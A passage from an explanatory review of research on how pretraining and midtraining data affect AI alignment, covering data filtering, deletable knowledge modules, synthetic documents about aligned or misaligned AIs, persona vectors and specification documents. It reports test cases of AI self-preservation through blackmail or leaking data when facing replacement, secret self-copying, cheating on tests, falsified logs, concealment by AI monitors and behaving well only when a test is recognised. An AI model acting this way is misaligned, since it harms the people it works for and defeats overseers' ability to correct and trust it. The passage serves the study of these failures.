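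| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Articles about ethics added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added and used in the search | 8.4% |

A model trained only on safe text was less safe than one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the first model never having seen unsafe patterns, which would leave it unable to respond to them properly. This fits the 4chan result, although removing text also changes the variety of the corpus in other ways.

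The improvement from rewriting is harder to interpret because the rewritten texts include both information about harmful subjects and disapproval of them, so the model gets the concept and the evaluation together. The refusal dialogues also demonstrate the desired behaviour. Training on a version rewritten in neutral language would show how much of the gain came from understanding the subjects and how much from reading the disapproval.

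O'Brien and colleagues tested models from this project and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. This supports their view that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, varied when the rewritten texts, refusals and tags entered the corpus. Some models had them from the start. Others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, or for all of it. With ordinary text generation, the models trained only on safe text throughout were again the least safe before fine-tuning, and those that began the interventions after 20% or 60% were the safest.

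Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes to separate safe from harmful text in the models' representations. The probes did best on models that had the interventions from the start, especially when these included the tags. These models had the clearest concept of harmful text, but they gave the safest output only when the researchers used the search procedure that avoids the tag, so the concept helped most when the procedure made use of it. Models that started earlier also saw more of the new text in total, so timing may not be the only cause, although safety did not simply increase with the amount.

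### Confining knowledge to separate modules

Filtering forces a developer to make one choice for all users, even though a vaccine researcher may need the virology that the developer wants to keep from everyone else. Training a separate model for each group would be very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, proposes putting knowledge of each sensitive subject in a part of the network that can be deleted.

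Their method, GRAM, adds a small module of extra neurons to each layer for each subject. On virology text, the model uses both its general weights and its virology modules to predict the next word. Training updates the virology modules more often than the general weights, so most of what the model learns from virology ends up in those modules. On general text, training occasionally switches on a random module, so that the model works well with or without it.

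The researchers tested this on a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a subject's modules reduced the model's ability to predict text on that subject nearly as much as filtering the subject out of the training data, and this reduction withstood malicious fine-tuning about as well. Because each of the four subjects' modules can be kept or deleted, a single training run gives 16 possible versions of the model. Filtering would need a separate run for each version.

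GRAM did better than filtering when half the training text had no subject labels. An ordinary filter misses unlabelled virology, so the whole network learns from it. Roland and colleagues kept all the modules on for unlabelled text. The virology modules were already specialised, so they could absorb much of the unlabelled virology, and deleting those modules removed what they had absorbed.

The researchers tested models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models were better at the deleted subjects than smaller ones, but the gap between their general abilities and their abilities in those subjects was wider. The researchers have not yet worked out how to turn such a model into an assistant. Anthropic has not used the method in its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

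These tests all measure how well a model predicts text, so they don't show which concepts remain after a module is removed. The medical probes suggest that a model could still recognise virology as a subject while knowing little about it. For dangerous knowledge, that would be close to ideal, because the model could learn to refuse questions that it also lacked the knowledge to answer.

The method is much less suited to a concept such as deception, which isn't confined to separate documents that a developer can label. If a module did capture deception, deleting it might make the model tell fewer elaborate lies but also make it worse at noticing when a user is trying to deceive it.

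## Training on documents about how AI systems behave

Pretraining corpora also contain a lot of text about AI, from safety research to novels in which a machine turns on its makers. A model that later becomes an AI assistant learns to predict this text too. If premise 3 is right, and a model learns to give distinctions the same weight they have in its corpus, then descriptions of AI systems in the corpus should affect how the assistant behaves.

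### Self-fulfilling misalignment

A model is misaligned if it acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that text about misaligned AI helps to produce misaligned AI. Alex Turner discussed it in a 2025 essay that influenced the experiments of Tice and colleagues. It works in three steps:

1. The corpus describes AI systems, often as deceptive or hungry for power.
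2. The model learns from these descriptions what an AI system is likely to do.
3. A prompt introduces the next speaker as an AI. The model predicts what such a speaker would do, and this prediction becomes its behaviour.

The third step relies on out-of-context learning, in which a model applies a statement from its training data that the prompt does not repeat. For example, a model might be trained on many articles reporting that a certain chatbot always answers in verse, but on no examples of those answers. It has learned out of context if it then answers in verse when a prompt gives it that chatbot's name.

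Tice and colleagues call the result of the first two steps an alignment prior, the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model (a model before post-training) draws from when prompted to act as a particular persona. For example, if a prompt tells a base model that it is an AI about to be shut down, and the AI secretly copies itself in three of ten continuations, the model's prior for that misaligned act is about 0.3. The same model could have a very different prior when prompted to act as a nurse or a pirate.

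Anthropic has used the hypothesis to explain why its Claude models resorted to blackmail in some tests. According to Euronews (2026), the company believes the behaviour came from internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. It said later models, whose training included ethical reasoning and positive portrayals of AI, never blackmailed anyone. But several things changed between those models, so their improvement doesn't show what caused the original behaviour.

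### Four models and four corpora

In a controlled experiment, Tice and colleagues compared four language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The midtraining data included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarize the models with the test format.

| Model | Change to the corpus |
|---|---|
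| Unfiltered | none |
| Filtered | most text about AI replaced with other text from the corpus |
| Misalignment documents | about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI chooses a misaligned action |
| Alignment documents | about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI chooses an aligned action |

The filter used word lists to remove any document that mentioned, say, Skynet or OpenAI, and any that combined a term such as "robot" with a negative word such as "manipulates". Tice and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little, and the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. It removed a news report on a university discussion of military ethics from the midtraining data.

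For the test, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each describes a situation and two possible actions, one of which is misaligned but would help an AI achieve almost any goal. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts. For each one, language models wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind, in forms such as news reports, research papers and film plots. The documents also explained why the AI had rejected the other action. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends to new situations.

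The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action when the prompt told them they were an AI.

| Model | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment documents | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment documents | 9% | 6% |

The alignment documents had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The misalignment documents had a small effect on the matched questions and none on the others. Adding alignment documents worked much better than filtering bad examples out of the corpus, and doing both worked only slightly better than adding the documents alone.

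The unfiltered model's 45% needs careful interpretation because random guessing would give 50%. A model that always picks the first option would also score 50%, since Tice and colleagues presented every question in both orders. If a model picks the first option regardless of content on a share *s* of questions, and chooses the misaligned action at a rate *m* on the rest, its measured rate is

*s*/2 + (1 − *s*)*m*.

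The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position, but for most prompts the models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. At 60%, *s* is 0.2, which would raise a rate of 31% to only about 35%. For the rate to reach 45%, the model would have to pick the first option about 87% of the time. So position alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models, but some of the unfiltered model's answers may reflect confusion more than an expectation that AIs misbehave.

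Removing text about AI also had a drawback, because the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on a separate test of narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. Tice and colleagues suspect that the filtered model had a poor concept of how an AI system should behave, which pushed its answers towards chance. Besides removing bad examples, the filter may have weakened the model's concept of an AI.

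The researchers also tried long stories that portrayed AI positively, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These reduced misaligned choices much less than the synthetic documents did, possibly because most of the stories' text is plot and scenery. The synthetic documents may also have closely resembled the test questions, in which case part of their success came from teaching the models how to answer such questions.

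To check that the questions had clear answers, the researchers gave them to GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. It chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. GPT-5.2 could therefore tell the two actions apart almost perfectly.

### After post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The table shows misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents. For the last column, the researchers prompted the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

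| Model | Before post-training | After | After, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misalignment documents | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Alignment documents | 9% | 13% | 9% |

After post-training, the alignment documents still helped, but their advantage over the unfiltered corpus had shrunk from 36 points to 22. The model trained on them became slightly worse during post-training, perhaps because the safety examples covered misuse, such as requests for toxic text, rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI itself. Further fine-tuning on Python code and multiple-choice questions left the differences between the models largely intact.

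The model trained on misalignment documents went from worst to second best. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added toxic text to a corpus. The result contradicts a simple version of self-fulfilling misalignment, in which more text about bad AIs always makes the assistant worse.

The documents are also only one of many influences. OLMo 3 7B, whose post-training recipe Tice and colleagues largely followed, was not trained on their documents but chose the misaligned action 15% of the time, close to the 13% for the model trained on them. However, OLMo 3 also differed in its pretraining and went through reinforcement learning.

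The alignment documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, accuracy fell further, from 66% to 55%, when the documents were present throughout training. But it fell to 54% with misalignment documents, so the drop probably didn't come from teaching good behaviour. It could have come from the synthetic text, the changed order of the data, or chance, since the researchers' budget allowed only one training run for each corpus.

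### Adding the documents late

Adding documents throughout pretraining requires training a new model from scratch, so Tice and colleagues also tried adding them only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training at the end. Both late versions used about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents, compared with 5.5 billion for the versions that had them throughout. The table again shows misaligned choices on the matched questions.

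| When the documents were added | Alignment documents: base model | After post-training | Misalignment documents: base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9% | 13% | 51% | 27% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 67% | 45% |
| At the very end | 1% | 15% | 74% | 46% |

In the base models, documents added later in training had larger effects, even though there were far fewer of them. After post-training, alignment documents worked best when they were included throughout pretraining, but adding them only at the very end worked nearly as well. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit on these questions without repeating pretraining.

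The rates of 67% and 74% are well above chance, so guessing and position can't explain them. They are the study's clearest evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment. The unfiltered model's rate was still 35% after post-training, so much of the effect survived. Misalignment documents led to a better assistant only when the model was trained on them from the beginning, and nobody has a good explanation for this. The model that had them throughout even became less misaligned in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although its share of misalignment documents stayed the same. Each condition had only one run, so random variation in training is hard to rule out.

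### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a broad change in behaviour caused by narrow fine-tuning. For example, a model fine-tuned only on bad medical advice may express contempt for people or a desire for power in unrelated conversations. If alignment documents had given a model firm values, one might expect those values to limit this spread.

Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. All four became broadly misaligned, and no corpus protected against this consistently better than the others. After the financial training, the model trained on the alignment documents answered a question about ruling the world by recommending absolute censorship.

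OpenAI found a "toxic persona" feature that becomes more active after fine-tuning on incorrect advice. Steering a model along a feature of this kind strengthened or weakened emergent misalignment, and a small amount of further fine-tuning, even on data unrelated to the original bad advice, could reverse the misalignment. This suggests that alignment documents may make a good character the default for an AI without removing the bad characters the model learned from the rest of its corpus, so fine-tuning could still switch the model to one of them.

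*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a related experiment in a small artificial setting. The researchers varied how much of the pretraining data came from a misaligned version of it. For easy tasks, this share had little effect on how widely misalignment later spread. For a hard task, the spread to other areas, as a fraction of the change on the task itself, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. The researchers suggest that a model needs earlier exposure to a hard misaligned behaviour to build representations that let the behaviour spread. The pretraining corpus may therefore affect emergent misalignment, but it is unknown whether it does so in full-sized language models for the same reason.

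### A larger model with reasoning training

Tice and colleagues used small models, simple questions and no reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model that the company released in 2025. The researchers started from one pretrained model and prepared three versions:

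- One trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' alignment documents, about 340 million tokens.
- One trained on the same number of misalignment documents.
- One skipped this stage and served as the baseline.

All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training, which could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents. The three finished models had similar general abilities.

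The tests ranged from the original questions to tasks that were much less like the documents.

| Tests | What they measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues' questions | choice between two described actions | alignment documents best, baseline second, misalignment documents worst |
| Seven chat tests | for example, deception, blackmail and compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | little consistent difference between the two kinds of document, and both at or above the baseline |
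| Agentic tests | secret rule-breaking and cheating during longer tasks | no significant difference on average |

On the original questions, the differences were smaller than in the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and all three versions mostly chose well. The differences were even smaller on the textbook questions.

The two kinds of document led to similar scores in five of the seven chat tests. The model trained on alignment documents did better on the blackmail test, while the model trained on misalignment documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being in difficult situations, such as those with long-term consequences. The baseline did substantially worse than both models on these two tests.

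The agentic tests included programming problems with no honest solution, so a model that passed the automatic checks must have cheated. Training on the alignment documents gave the best results on tests for colluding with another AI and falsifying logs, but the worst on a test of checking long documents. With this many comparisons, some wins and losses would occur by chance.

Some of the experiment's results favor alignment documents. Their effect on the original questions survived extensive reinforcement learning, and they did not noticeably reduce the model's abilities. The two agentic tests on which they did best were also close to the documents' themes. But a developer wants an assistant that behaves well in situations no document covers, and there the aligned examples had no consistent advantage over the misaligned ones.

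### Why both kinds of document might help

OpenAI's researchers suggest that both kinds of document made alignment more salient, meaning that the model more readily noticed when a situation raised questions of honesty, oversight or harm. The misalignment documents did not make behaviour worse than the baseline in the chat tests, which they should have done if the models had simply copied the AIs in the documents.

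Two documents from the experiment show how this could happen. In one, an AI monitor reviewing another AI's code chooses to disclose what it finds. In the other, an AI monitor notices a security flaw and keeps quiet. Although the monitors make opposite choices, a model could learn from either document to distinguish disclosure from concealment and to connect that distinction with AI systems.

On this account, the documents mainly strengthened a concept, and other parts of training determined what the model did with it. OpenAI's researchers propose that a more salient concept helps a model learn good behaviour from fewer examples in reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning stage contained no safety training. Scores on most of the chat tests improved during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, but it's unclear why that training would reward a model for noticing concealment.

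The results of Tice and colleagues fit a mixture of the two effects. After post-training, their unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 35% of the time, compared with 27% for the model trained on misalignment documents and 13% for the model trained on alignment documents. Both kinds of document were associated with a drop of at least 8 points, which salience could explain. The alignment documents were associated with a further 14-point drop, which depended on what the AIs in the documents did. This split holds only for documents present throughout pretraining, because misalignment documents added later made the finished models worse.

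Other explanations for the chat results are possible:

- **Extra training.** The baseline skipped the additional 340 million tokens altogether. Documents on an unrelated subject might have raised the scores too, and the experiment had no such control.
- **Disapproval in the misalignment documents.** A news report about an AI that hides a flaw usually treats this as a failure. The model might learn the disapproval along with the behaviour, much as Maini and colleagues' models did from rewritten harmful text.
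- **Different characters.** The model may not connect a fictional AI monitor with the assistant it later becomes. This would explain why the two kinds of document had similar effects, but not why both beat the baseline.
- **Chance.** The researchers trained one model of each kind, and the gap from the baseline was large on only two of the seven tests.

The documents may also have taught the models to recognise tests. Many of them, including the report of the silent AI monitor, describe safety experiments. A model that detects signs of a test may behave well for that reason but differently in ordinary use. OpenAI's researchers raised this possibility but did not test it.

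The results give mixed evidence on whether recognising tests explained the gains. The two tests with large gains used invented situations, which a model might recognise as tests, while the deception test used real ChatGPT conversations and did not show a large gain. However, models seem to recognise agentic tests more easily than chat tests. In a study by Needham and colleagues, which The Decoder reported, the best models scored only 0.71 to 0.77 at recognising tests in pure chat, compared with 0.81 for people, but came much closer to people's almost perfect score in agentic scenarios. If recognising tests explained the gains, we might expect them to be at least as large in the agentic tests, where there were none on average. But if all three versions already recognised the agentic tests easily, training on the documents would not have improved their recognition.

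Researchers could separate these explanations by training two more versions of the model, one on the same amount of unrelated text and the other on neutral documents that explain deception and oversight without describing any AI's choice. If the neutral documents helped as much as the original documents, salience would be the likely cause. To check for test awareness, researchers could compare how often each version's reasoning mentions being tested, and see whether its behaviour changes when they remove the signs of a test.

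### Starting from the first token

OpenAI's researchers added their documents after pretraining and suggested that earlier exposure might have a more lasting effect. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested adding text from the start of pretraining, written in the future assistant's voice rather than describing how AIs behave.

The researchers started with a written set of values. A language model read part of a web document and wrote a short first-person comment judging the content by those values. The researchers inserted the comment where the model had stopped reading, after a marker introducing the assistant. They did this for every document rated harmful and for a similar amount of harmless text, about 10% of all documents. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text.

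Post-training then used conversations in which the assistant spoke in the same voice. The researchers call this persona binding, because it connects the assistant to the character the model learned in pretraining.

They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Some were trained on the comments from the start, some only during midtraining, some at both times and some not at all. The early and late versions were trained on exactly the same tokens, so the comparison isolates the effect of timing better than the one by Tice and colleagues, in which the late versions were trained on far fewer synthetic documents than the early ones.

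The results depended on the test. Models trained with the comments from the start were better at choosing answers that complied with the written values. They also chose fewer risky actions in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. Adding the comments only in midtraining did not reduce risky choices in these dilemmas. The researchers also ranked the values that the models' choices favoured. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest for models trained with the comments from the start, and learning and creativity ranked highest for the others.

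The result was different for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. All the models trained with comments resisted jailbreaks better than those trained without comments, and adding the comments in midtraining worked at least as well as including them from the start.

The advantage of starting early grew with scale on the harder tests. On the moral dilemmas, the advantage was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for the larger model. On the hard questions about the written values, it grew from about 7 points to 14. Two model sizes are too few to predict the advantage in a much larger model.

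These findings seem to conflict with Tice and colleagues' success with late documents. Perhaps late training is enough to change behaviour close to the training material, such as choosing between actions that thousands of documents have described, while broader changes in a model's priorities take longer. The form of the text may matter too. In the smaller model, third-person comments raised scores on the written values barely above those of a model without comments. The documents OpenAI used mostly describe AIs from the outside, which might be one reason their effect did not spread further.

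That result also suggests that salience can't explain all of the improvement, since third-person comments presumably raise the same moral questions. But Minder and colleagues didn't test comments that expressed the opposite values, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the particular values and how much from the model practising moral judgements millions of times.

The early version lost most of its advantage on the moral dilemmas without persona binding, that is, when the post-training conversations used ordinary answers instead of the character's voice. Another test showed that something learned in pretraining had carried over to the assistant. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the written values. The early version still cited that article 21% as often, on average, as it had with the full set, while the model without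 comments never cited it.

Further training weakened the effect. After fine-tuning on chemistry texts, all the models did worse on the written values and the dilemmas, although the early versions still did better than the others. On one set of jailbreaks, the success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early comments gave no clear protection. Mixing in 5% safety examples largely prevented these losses. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning, which might reduce the benefits of the comments, as it may have done with OpenAI's documents.

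### Behaviour and representations

These experiments on AI documents and first-person comments all measured what models wrote or which answers they preferred, so they do not show whether the training created a new concept, strengthened an old one, or changed which character a model associates with the word "AI". Tice and colleagues released their models partly so that others could examine their internals, but no published study appears to have compared the models' representations.

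Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, did look inside another model, OLMo 3 7B, at 17 points during pretraining. They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), rudeness and humour. For each trait, they had the model continue texts about a character who showed it and texts about a character who showed the opposite. They kept the continuations that expressed the intended trait and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages,

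*v* = *h*₊ − *h*₋,

is the persona vector. They then added a scaled version of *v* to the model's activations and measured whether the trait became stronger in its output.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely any effect even at the end of pretraining. Vectors from early in pretraining could also steer the finished assistant. The earliest pointed in a rather different direction from the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Results were similar for the Apertus 8B model.

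This is far earlier than in She and colleagues' study, where the direction for anger had no notable effect on the Crystal model until 68% of training was complete. The two studies used different models, traits and ways of finding directions, so it isn't clear which of these explains the difference in timing.

If Tice and colleagues' models developed in the same way, they had a direction for evil long before midtraining. Documents added during midtraining would then be more likely to change how the models connect AI with good or bad characters than to teach them what a bad character is. This would fit the finding that a small number of late documents had large effects, but it is an inference from a different model.

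Researchers could test this on the released models in two ways. They could train linear probes to separate honest from deceptive acts by AIs. If the documents mainly made the concept more salient, the probes might work better on both models trained on synthetic documents than on the unfiltered one. They could also find a persona vector in each model and measure how far the prompt "You are an AI assistant" moves the representation along it. If the documents changed what the model expects of an AI, the alignment and misalignment documents should shift this measurement in opposite directions.

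## Training on documents that explain principles

Most of the documents that OpenAI and Tice et al. used describe how AI systems act. A developer can also write documents that explain the principles behind the behaviour it wants. Anthropic publishes such principles in a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI in its Model Spec. Developers usually teach a specification of this kind by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations, which are conversations where the assistant behaves as the specification requires. But a set of demonstrations usually fits more than one principle, so the model may learn a different principle from the one its developer intended.

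### Cheese preferences that fit two values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of conversations in which an assistant expresses preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. A model trained on these conversations could learn to favour affordable things, things associated with America, or only certain cheeses. The conversations fit all three possibilities, so they don't determine which one the model learns. The difference would appear only in a new situation, such as a choice between a cheap imported bicycle and an expensive American car.

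Li and colleagues' solution is to midtrain a model on synthetic documents that discuss the specification and the reasons for it. They wrote two specifications, one explaining the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by pro-America values. For each specification, they trained a separate copy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on documents about it, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the fine-tuning data was identical, the difference came from the documents.

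The documents could have had this effect in two ways. They might make a model more pro-America whatever training follows, or they might change what the model learns from the cheese conversations. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated the two by calculating

*I* = *T*(documents and cheese) − *T*(cheese only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither),

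where *T* is how often the model expresses the value. Suppose the four rates are 75%, 52%, 60% and 50%. The documents then add 10 points without the cheese conversations and 23 points with them, so *I* is 13 points. If the documents added the same amount in both cases, *I* would be zero.

Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. Across the 12 combinations of model and value, *I* was clearly positive in six, marginally positive in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. For Llama, *I* was 0.16 for the pro-America value and −0.04 for affordability. The reproduction used one training run per condition, whereas Li and colleagues used four, and some of the original data was unavailable. Still, the results suggest that documents are more reliable at directly shifting a model's values than at determining what it learns from ambiguous demonstrations.

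### An agent that faces replacement

In Li and colleagues' main safety test, the model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data or endangering an employee. The specification for this test explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why "the end justifies the means" is poor reasoning for a model with limited knowledge. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning conversations were single questions and answers without tools, so they were very different from the test.

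The rival method was based on deliberative alignment, which fine-tunes a model on answers that include written reasoning about the specification. The table shows how often the models took a misaligned action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning with written reasoning | 5% | 7% |

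Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the combined result. Baines and colleagues retested the released models and got similar results for Qwen2.5 (3.3% with documents and 47.9% without). For Qwen3 they got 10.7% with documents and 14.0% without, so the documents' advantage on that model may be small.

The benefit of the documents also depends on how much fine-tuning data is available. Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same result, and Qwen3 needed about 10 times fewer when the demonstrations included reasoning. At the largest amounts, however, Qwen3 did about equally well without the documents, with misalignment near zero either way. A harder test might still show a difference. But a company with plenty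 of good demonstrations might gain little from the documents, and Li and colleagues warn that the benefit might not last through extensive reasoning training.

### Rules and reasons

Li and colleagues also used their method to compare three ways of writing a specification with the same five rules. One version gave only the rules, one added the reasons for each rule, and one added more detailed subrules until it was as long as the version with reasons. They used the same amount of training data for each version.

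Adding subrules and adding reasons both reduced misaligned behaviour. Reasons worked better than subrules against policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5, this occurred in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. The rates on Qwen3 were 6%, 2% and 0%. This may be because a reason can also rule out misreadings that the subrules don't cover.

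*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with demonstrations. Anthropic researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the assistant resisting honeypots, which are invented situations that offer an AI a tempting but harmful action. The rate of misaligned actions on similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions that led the assistant to discuss its values, and removed the instructions before training. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%, even though the assistant made the same choices in both datasets.

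A much smaller dataset worked equally well. In it, users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, so the assistant never faces the temptation itself. But a model had also rewritten each answer to fit the constitution better, and without that step the misalignment rate was 19%. The result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from giving reasons and how much from giving better answers.

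### Documents about Claude's constitution

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail by earlier Claude models to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat. They think that when a model with tools faced a dramatic situation, it fell back on expectations about AI behavior learned from its pretraining data. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

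They tried to change these expectations with two kinds of synthetic document. Some were blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts that discussed the constitution. Others were stories about AIs that follow it, and these narrated the characters' reasoning and feelings. Together, the documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misaligned behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

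The baseline model skipped the document stage, so extra training could account for some of the improvement, as in OpenAI's experiment. It probably doesn't account for all of the improvement, because some types of document worked better than others.

The researchers also turned each document into a chat, with a user asking a question and the assistant answering with the document's content. Models learned the facts of the constitution better from the documents than from the chats, but the documents' advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that pretraining gets a model used to learning facts from documents, while the chats might teach it that the assistant makes things up on this subject.

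A model might also learn to recite the constitution without adopting it. The experimental models that recalled more of the constitution also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less. This is encouraging, but larger document sets could have improved recall and behaviour separately. The models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and the gap remained in the production model Claude Opus 4.5. To some extent, the models had learned the constitution as facts about a character called Claude.

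To see whether the effect would last, Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on constitution documents. The benefits of the documents persisted. However, this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

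### The Charter and the Coin

Baines and colleagues tested what happens when later training conflicts with the documents. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to crews, and gave the clerks one of two principles. Under the Coin principle, the clerk chooses the cheapest crew. Under the Charter, which ignores price, a crew must have enough skill for the voyage, have completed fewer than three voyages that week and hold any specialty required. Tie-breakers then decide between the qualified crews, starting with which has had the fewest voyages that year.

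One of their fine-tuning examples has a voyage of difficulty 4 and these crews:

| Crew | Skill | Total cost in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 |

Kest is the only crew with enough skill and also the cheapest, so Kest is the right answer under both principles. If Kest charged 600 coins, the right answer would still be Kest under the Charter but would be Uvara under the Coin principle.

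The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion parameters. One copy trained on documents about clerks who follow the Charter, another on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a control on unrelated text. After general instruction training, each copy was fine-tuned on 8,192 examples. In one condition, every example fitted both principles. In the others, 164 examples (2%) fitted only one. The table shows what the models then chose when the principles conflicted. In the remaining cases, they chose another crew or gave an unreadable answer.

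| Documents | All examples ambiguous | 164 examples favour Coin | 164 examples favour the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% Charter, 7% Coin | 13% Charter, 82% Coin | 92% Charter, 5% Coin |
| Unrelated text | 37% Charter, 55% Coin | 5% Charter, 92% Coin | 77% Charter, 9% Coin |
| Coin | 5% Charter, 92% Coin | 0% Charter, 62% Coin | 38% Charter, 46% Coin |

The documents made a very large difference when the examples were ambiguous. With 164 examples favouring Coin, the Charter-trained model's share of Charter choices fell from 90% to 13%, 8 points above the control. Training on about five times as many Charter documents raised that share only to 17%.

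The effect of the Coin documents held up better against conflicting examples. After 164 examples favouring the Charter, the Coin-trained model still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, compared with 9% for the control. The control tended to choose the cheapest crew after ambiguous training, so the Coin documents may have been harder to override because they reinforced an existing tendency. However, most conditions had only one training run, and smaller models trained on Coin documents were much less resistant to conflicting examples.

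Two percent is a small share of the data, but the other 8,028 examples fit both principles, so the 164 contain all the evidence in fine-tuning about which one is right. Suppose the documents made the Charter a million times as probable as Coin, and each conflicting example is ten times as probable under Coin. The odds in favour of the Charter after *n* such examples are

10⁶ / 10ⁿ.

After six examples the odds are even, and after 164 they overwhelmingly favour Coin. Neural networks don't update this exactly, but the calculation shows how documents could settle an ambiguous case and still have little influence once the examples point the other way.

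This explanation is incomplete, because the documents still lost most of their effect when the evidence was balanced. In that experiment, 10% of the examples favoured the Charter, 10% favoured Coin and the rest were ambiguous. Perhaps inconsistent examples teach a model to choose inconsistently.

The documents gave more protection in the test with the email agent. Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of Li and colleagues' demonstrations with responses that violated the specification. Misalignment in Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model without the documents. When they replaced 20% of the demonstrations, misalignment reached 67%, about the same as before any alignment training. Qwen3 was less sensitive and returned to its starting level only when they replaced 80%.

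### Rules without demonstrations

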